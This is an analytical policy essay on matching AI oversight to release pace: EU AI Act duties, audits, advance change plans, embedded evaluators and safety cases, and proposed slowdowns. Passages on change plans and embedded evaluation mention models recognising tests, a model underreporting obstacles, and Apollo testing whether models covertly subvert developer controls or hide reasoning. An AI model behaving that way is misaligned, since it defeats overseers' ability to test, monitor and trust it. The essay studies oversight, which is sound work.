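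Jasanoff and her colleagues want conversations about new technologies to last "for as long as it takes" to build new norms, and they want the public to help decide which questions to ask. They also want societies to keep reopening those questions as they gain experience. This supports making rules slowly and revisiting them, but it gives no reason to delay an individual application for a year. Someone could accept the whole argument and still want each model reviewed in 30 days.

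A longer conference in 1975 might not have prevented the fights over modified crops, since some were about trade and corporate power. But short deadlines do seem to narrow what gets discussed, and this applies to AI at least as well. A committee that had to write rules in a few months would probably stick to the dangers it could already test for, such as hacking, and leave aside harder questions about who benefits and how much risk the public will accept.

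How long a society can safely deliberate depends on what happens in the meantime. The 1974 moratorium gave biologists time to argue before the experiments went further. AI companies have paused some of their own work for days or weeks, but no general halt delays new models while governments deliberate. If the discussion took as long as it did for recombinant DNA, the companies would make dozens of release decisions before it ended.

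## Ways to fit review to the pace of AI

A review body that can't finish reviewing one frontier model before the next arrives could hire more people. It could also review something that changes more slowly than models, such as the company that makes them. It could approve a range of changes in advance, or put reviewers inside the company while a model is still in training. Failing that, a government could slow releases until the reviewers can keep up.

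### Reviewing the developer

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that sell general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Companies must test these models, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

The Code of Practice, published by the European Commission in July 2025, describes how a company can meet these duties. A company that signs it writes a safety framework, which sets out how much risk it will accept and what it will do when a model exceeds that level. The company reassesses the framework every year. By the time it puts a model on the European market, it normally sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. For its most capable models, it updates the report at least every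 six months.

The release goes ahead without the AI Office having to approve the report. But since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused but is still bound by the Act.

The Code also lets a company reuse earlier work. If it has fully assessed one model, it can do a less thorough assessment of another that is "similarly safe or safer". Roughly, the second model must be built in much the same way, raise no new kind of danger and score no higher on the relevant tests. This would help with the small, cheap models that make up most releases, but not with a model that sets new records, because it usually scores higher than anything its developer has already assessed.

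Illinois SB 315 provides for yearly audits of frontier developers from 2028. With a new leader every seven weeks, the lead would change about seven times between audits. An audit of Anthropic for 2026 would have had to cover at least ten launches, and most of those models would no longer be the company's best.

The auditor would be too late to stop any of those launches, but could still check things that outlast a model, such as whether staff followed the company's procedures each time, whether anyone overruled a safety recommendation, and whether the monitoring worked. An auditor at OpenAI would have found plenty to report in the warning signs that the company missed before the attack on Hugging Face. But an audit that started in January 2027 would have come almost six months after the attack. Yearly audits therefore need something faster alongside them, such as the serious incident reports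 that companies file under the Code within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The main objection is that companies can produce good paperwork without being careful. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps a separate one of its own. An auditor can partly solve this by comparing the documents with what staff did, which requires access to internal records.

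### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a similar problem with medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can improve such a device by retraining it on new data, but a significant change to an approved device normally needs a new application. If every retraining required one, manufacturers would either wait for the FDA or stop improving their products.

The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device, and the FDA reviews both together. The plan has three parts:

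- a description of the changes the manufacturer expects to make
- a protocol for making and testing them, including the results that a changed device must achieve
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

Suppose a company sells software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays of adults. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new brands of scanner, provided that the new version still finds at least 95% of cases in a fixed set of test images. Under the plan, the company could release a retrained version without applying again only if it passed that test. A version for children would need a new application however well it performed, because the plan can't extend the software's intended use in that way.

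The FDA approved an early plan of this kind in February 2020, for Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. Congress wrote the approach into law in December 2022. For the most common type of device application, the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. The 2026 pathogen policy also has a 90-day period, but one FDA decision can cover years of updates.

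A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so nobody can list the tasks it must keep doing well. Training also changes abilities the developer wasn't trying to change. A company might retrain a model to write better software and find that it has also become better at breaking into computers. Tests are also less dependable than they are for X-ray software because, unlike that software, a general-purpose model may recognise that it is being tested.

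A narrower plan might still work. A developer could get advance approval to tighten safeguards, make a model cheaper to run or fix errors, as long as the new version stayed within agreed limits on tests of hacking, biology and deception. A version that exceeded a limit would go to full review.

Of the 27 models released over 90 days in the summer of 2026, only five came close to the record. If advance plans had covered the other 22, a body that took 90 days per review would have had about five cases open at once instead of 27. A body with a few specialist teams could manage that many.

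But such a plan protects people only against changes that its tests can detect. For example, a plan with no test of how fully a model reports known obstacles could have let GPT-6.2 Astra through. Reviewers could reduce this risk by giving each approval an expiry date and adding tests as they learned of new faults, but they could never list every fault in advance.

### Putting reviewers inside the company

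Outside evaluators have usually tested a nearly finished model for a few days or weeks before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company long before release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which an evaluator can't see by testing the model alone.

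On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for teams of outside evaluators with continuing, "employee-like access" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). They would check that a company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same.

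Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The comparison is useful but only partly reassuring. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Those supervisors had legal powers that AI evaluators lack.

By early December 2026, both companies had put part of the September promise into practice.

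| Evaluator and company | Work | Time | Main limits or concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments with employee-like access | Access began by October 15 | Anthropic chose the evaluator |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Embedded evaluation, led by its AI business Faculty | Announced in September | Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies have a joint business group |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer | Six people for four months | OpenAI chooses which staff they can interview |
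| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | No published length | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | No publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings | No published length | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

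Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that METR will publish the results of its assessments, and that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture fits this description less well, because it has had a partnership with Anthropic since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter against giving evaluation work to firms that have other significant business with the company being evaluated.

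OpenAI signed its four agreements on November 16, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They give outsiders much more access than before. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra before its release and now has four months, long enough for the leading model to change two or three times. But Apollo will study training and internal use, so its findings should stay relevant longer than those from a test of one model.

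The agreements still fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If someone whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

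OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It has agreed with Transluce to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI appears to be retreating from its promise. Both judgments seem right, since OpenAI let the evaluators in voluntarily.

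Employees' willingness to talk may matter as much as the formal terms. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed their account. If colleagues now think talking to evaluators is risky, evaluators will learn less from any interviews they are allowed.

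#### What evaluators may publish

Companies have a legitimate reason to protect trade secrets, but those secrets can overlap with evidence about safety. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025), OpenAI wrote that it reviewed and approved assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Two people told Reuters that, as late as October 5, 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking strict editorial control over embedded evaluators' reports. Anthropic disputed this as a description of all its discussions, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries the Reuters report. Anthropic said that it let evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but reserved the right to approve reports by new ones.

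The November agreements improve on OpenAI's earlier terms. Apollo says OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information but cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. If a redaction weakens the evidence for a conclusion, Apollo can say so. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can also take disputes there. In 2024, OpenAI gave that committee the power to delay a release. Without access to a body with that power, an evaluator who finds something alarming can only report it and hope the company acts.

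#### Safety cases

A safety case makes continuous review a condition for going ahead. The developer has to show with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use, so the reviewer doesn't have to prove it is dangerous.

Apollo's work at OpenAI shows what such an argument might contain. Apollo will examine four claims:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer's controls.
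2. Strong tests do not lead it to do so.
3. It has not tried to do so while staff were using it.
4. If it reasoned about doing so, someone could detect the reasoning.

Each claim covers a gap left by another. For example, a model might behave well in tests because it recognises them, so evidence from real use matters too. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators organise their work around trying to verify or refute claims like these.

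A regulator could require a company to pause a long training run at set points and continue only if the safety case still held. This would fit the pace of AI well because evidence would build up during training, so reviewers would not have to start from nothing at the end. The closest existing arrangement is OpenAI's set of safety reviews, in which OpenAI itself makes the decisions. The hard part is deciding what evidence is good enough, especially for the fourth claim, since GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less revealing than Sol's.

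### Slowing the releases

All these designs accept the companies' timetable. Employees of AI companies called for a slower pace in a letter in July 2026, and Amodei joined them in September. In 2023, he thought slowing down made little sense, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of capable agents. He now believes an extra year or two, spent on making models safer, could greatly reduce the danger. He also fears that, without a slowdown, companies' use of AI to build new AI will grow faster than their ability to control it.

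On November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. Government agencies or licensed third parties would do the tests, and the government could block a model it judged unsafe. Under the pacing principle, it could also stop training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

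The speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a powerful new model to help develop a better one. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, according to the Greek news report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (InfoCom, 2026).

The length of the wait matters, as a rough calculation shows. If a company finished a new model every 70 days, the average for Anthropic's Opus line, a 14-day wait would leave 56 days to use each model for research before the next was ready. A 60-day wait would leave 10 days, and a 90-day wait would leave none. During the wait, the company would have to do its research with older models, which would slow its work and lengthen the time between models. The effect could be large, since METR found that internal models were roughly doubling the speed of Anthropic's progress. The wait would not by itself delay sales to the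 public.

Anthropic has also postponed the main training run for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing advanced models after the calls to slow down. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 in November, the month it had planned to start the training run.

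Licensing would go further than a voluntary delay by requiring a company to get permission before training or releasing any model above a certain capability. Altman suggested a licensing agency to a Senate committee in May 2023, and *Certified Safe* later argued for mandatory approval. Work would then be on hold by default until it was approved, as it is for a proposal under P3CO. A licensing body would probably need a fast route for urgent work, like the 30-day review in the pathogen policy, because people defending computers against a new attack might need the latest model immediately.

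#### The case against slowing down

Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump has argued that strict rules could let China catch up, and he praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". At the end of September, his administration and several leading companies agreed to a voluntary accord under which the companies would work with outside auditors or evaluators.

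Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). The delay shows that a company can slow down when it finds a problem, but not that every company would, or that all would look equally hard for problems.

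International competition is the most serious objection. If American companies wait 90 days before each release and Chinese ones don't, the Americans lose some of their lead every time. Amodei replies that the United States can protect its lead by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, preventing people there from using data centres remotely, and guarding model weights against theft. American developers could then take more care without losing the lead. But these measures make it harder to get China to agree to a common pace, which Amodei also wants. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described his September proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development.

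Since August 2023, China has also required many generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register before opening to the public. The rules are largely about controlling the services' output, so they are a poor model for testing dangerous capabilities, but they show that a government can require approval without giving up on competing in AI.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's essay but thought research itself was unlikely to slow. He said companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Such a policy would protect customers but allow the most capable models to accumulate inside companies, where the 2026 incidents began.

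Others object to who is making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race when its chief executive called for a slower one. Amodei's November outline partly answers this objection, since it would make rules binding and let states go further. Some lawmakers still find it too weak. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that humans can't control. Amodei thinks stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable.

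### How the four designs differ

| Design | What reviewers examine | When | Default during review | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review the developer | The company's procedures, with reports on major models | At release, then every year or six months | The release goes ahead | In the EU, the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Approve changes in advance | A plan for future changes and how to test them | Once, before the first release | The first version waits, and later changes within the plan go ahead | The regulator, by refusing the plan or requiring a new application |
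| Review continuously | Training, internal use and monitoring | Throughout development | Work continues, unless a rule requires an accepted safety case first | At present, only the company |
| Slow the releases | Each powerful model and its safeguards | Before release, or before it helps build a successor | The model waits | The government, if licensing or Amodei's outline became law |

A government could combine these approaches. Embedded evaluators could gather evidence during training, so that a decision before release took days instead of months. An advance plan could cover the minor updates that followed, and yearly audits could check whether the evaluators had the access they were promised. Only the decision before release would need to delay anything, and only for the few models clearly more capable than the last.

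Such a combination would also be expensive and would depend on the same small group of experts at several points. METR is already working at both Anthropic and OpenAI. One measure under discussion to protect trade secrets would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would worsen the shortage of experts.

### How long AI law takes

Rule-making has been slow for AI too, as it was when it held up pathogen research. The European Commission proposed the AI Act on April 21, 2021, with no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, 1,198 days after the proposal and 39 days more than the whole US funding pause. The duties for general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year after that, on August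 2, 2026.

That makes 1,929 days from proposal to enforcement. All 17 models that led Epoch's index up to June 2026 came out during that time. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The Code of Practice took much less time. Drafting began on September 30, 2024, and the final version came out 283 days later, about ten weeks past its deadline. This supports keeping the basic duties in law and the technical details in a document that experts can revise more easily. But the Code could be written quickly only because the Act already existed, and the companies that signed it knew the duties would apply to them anyway.

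Before he called for slower development, Amodei wrote about the slowness of political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares them to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. His solution is for companies to adopt standards voluntarily while legislators work on binding ones.

American legislators may soon try again. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the prospects for regulation to change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, though the White House could resist any bill. If a bill introduced that month took as long as the AI Act, regulators would get their enforcement powers in spring 2032. By contrast, METR had access at Anthropic 33 days after Amodei's September essay, and OpenAI signed its agreements 32 days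 after that. The United States will therefore probably rely mostly on voluntary review for some years, and the companies can still change its terms.
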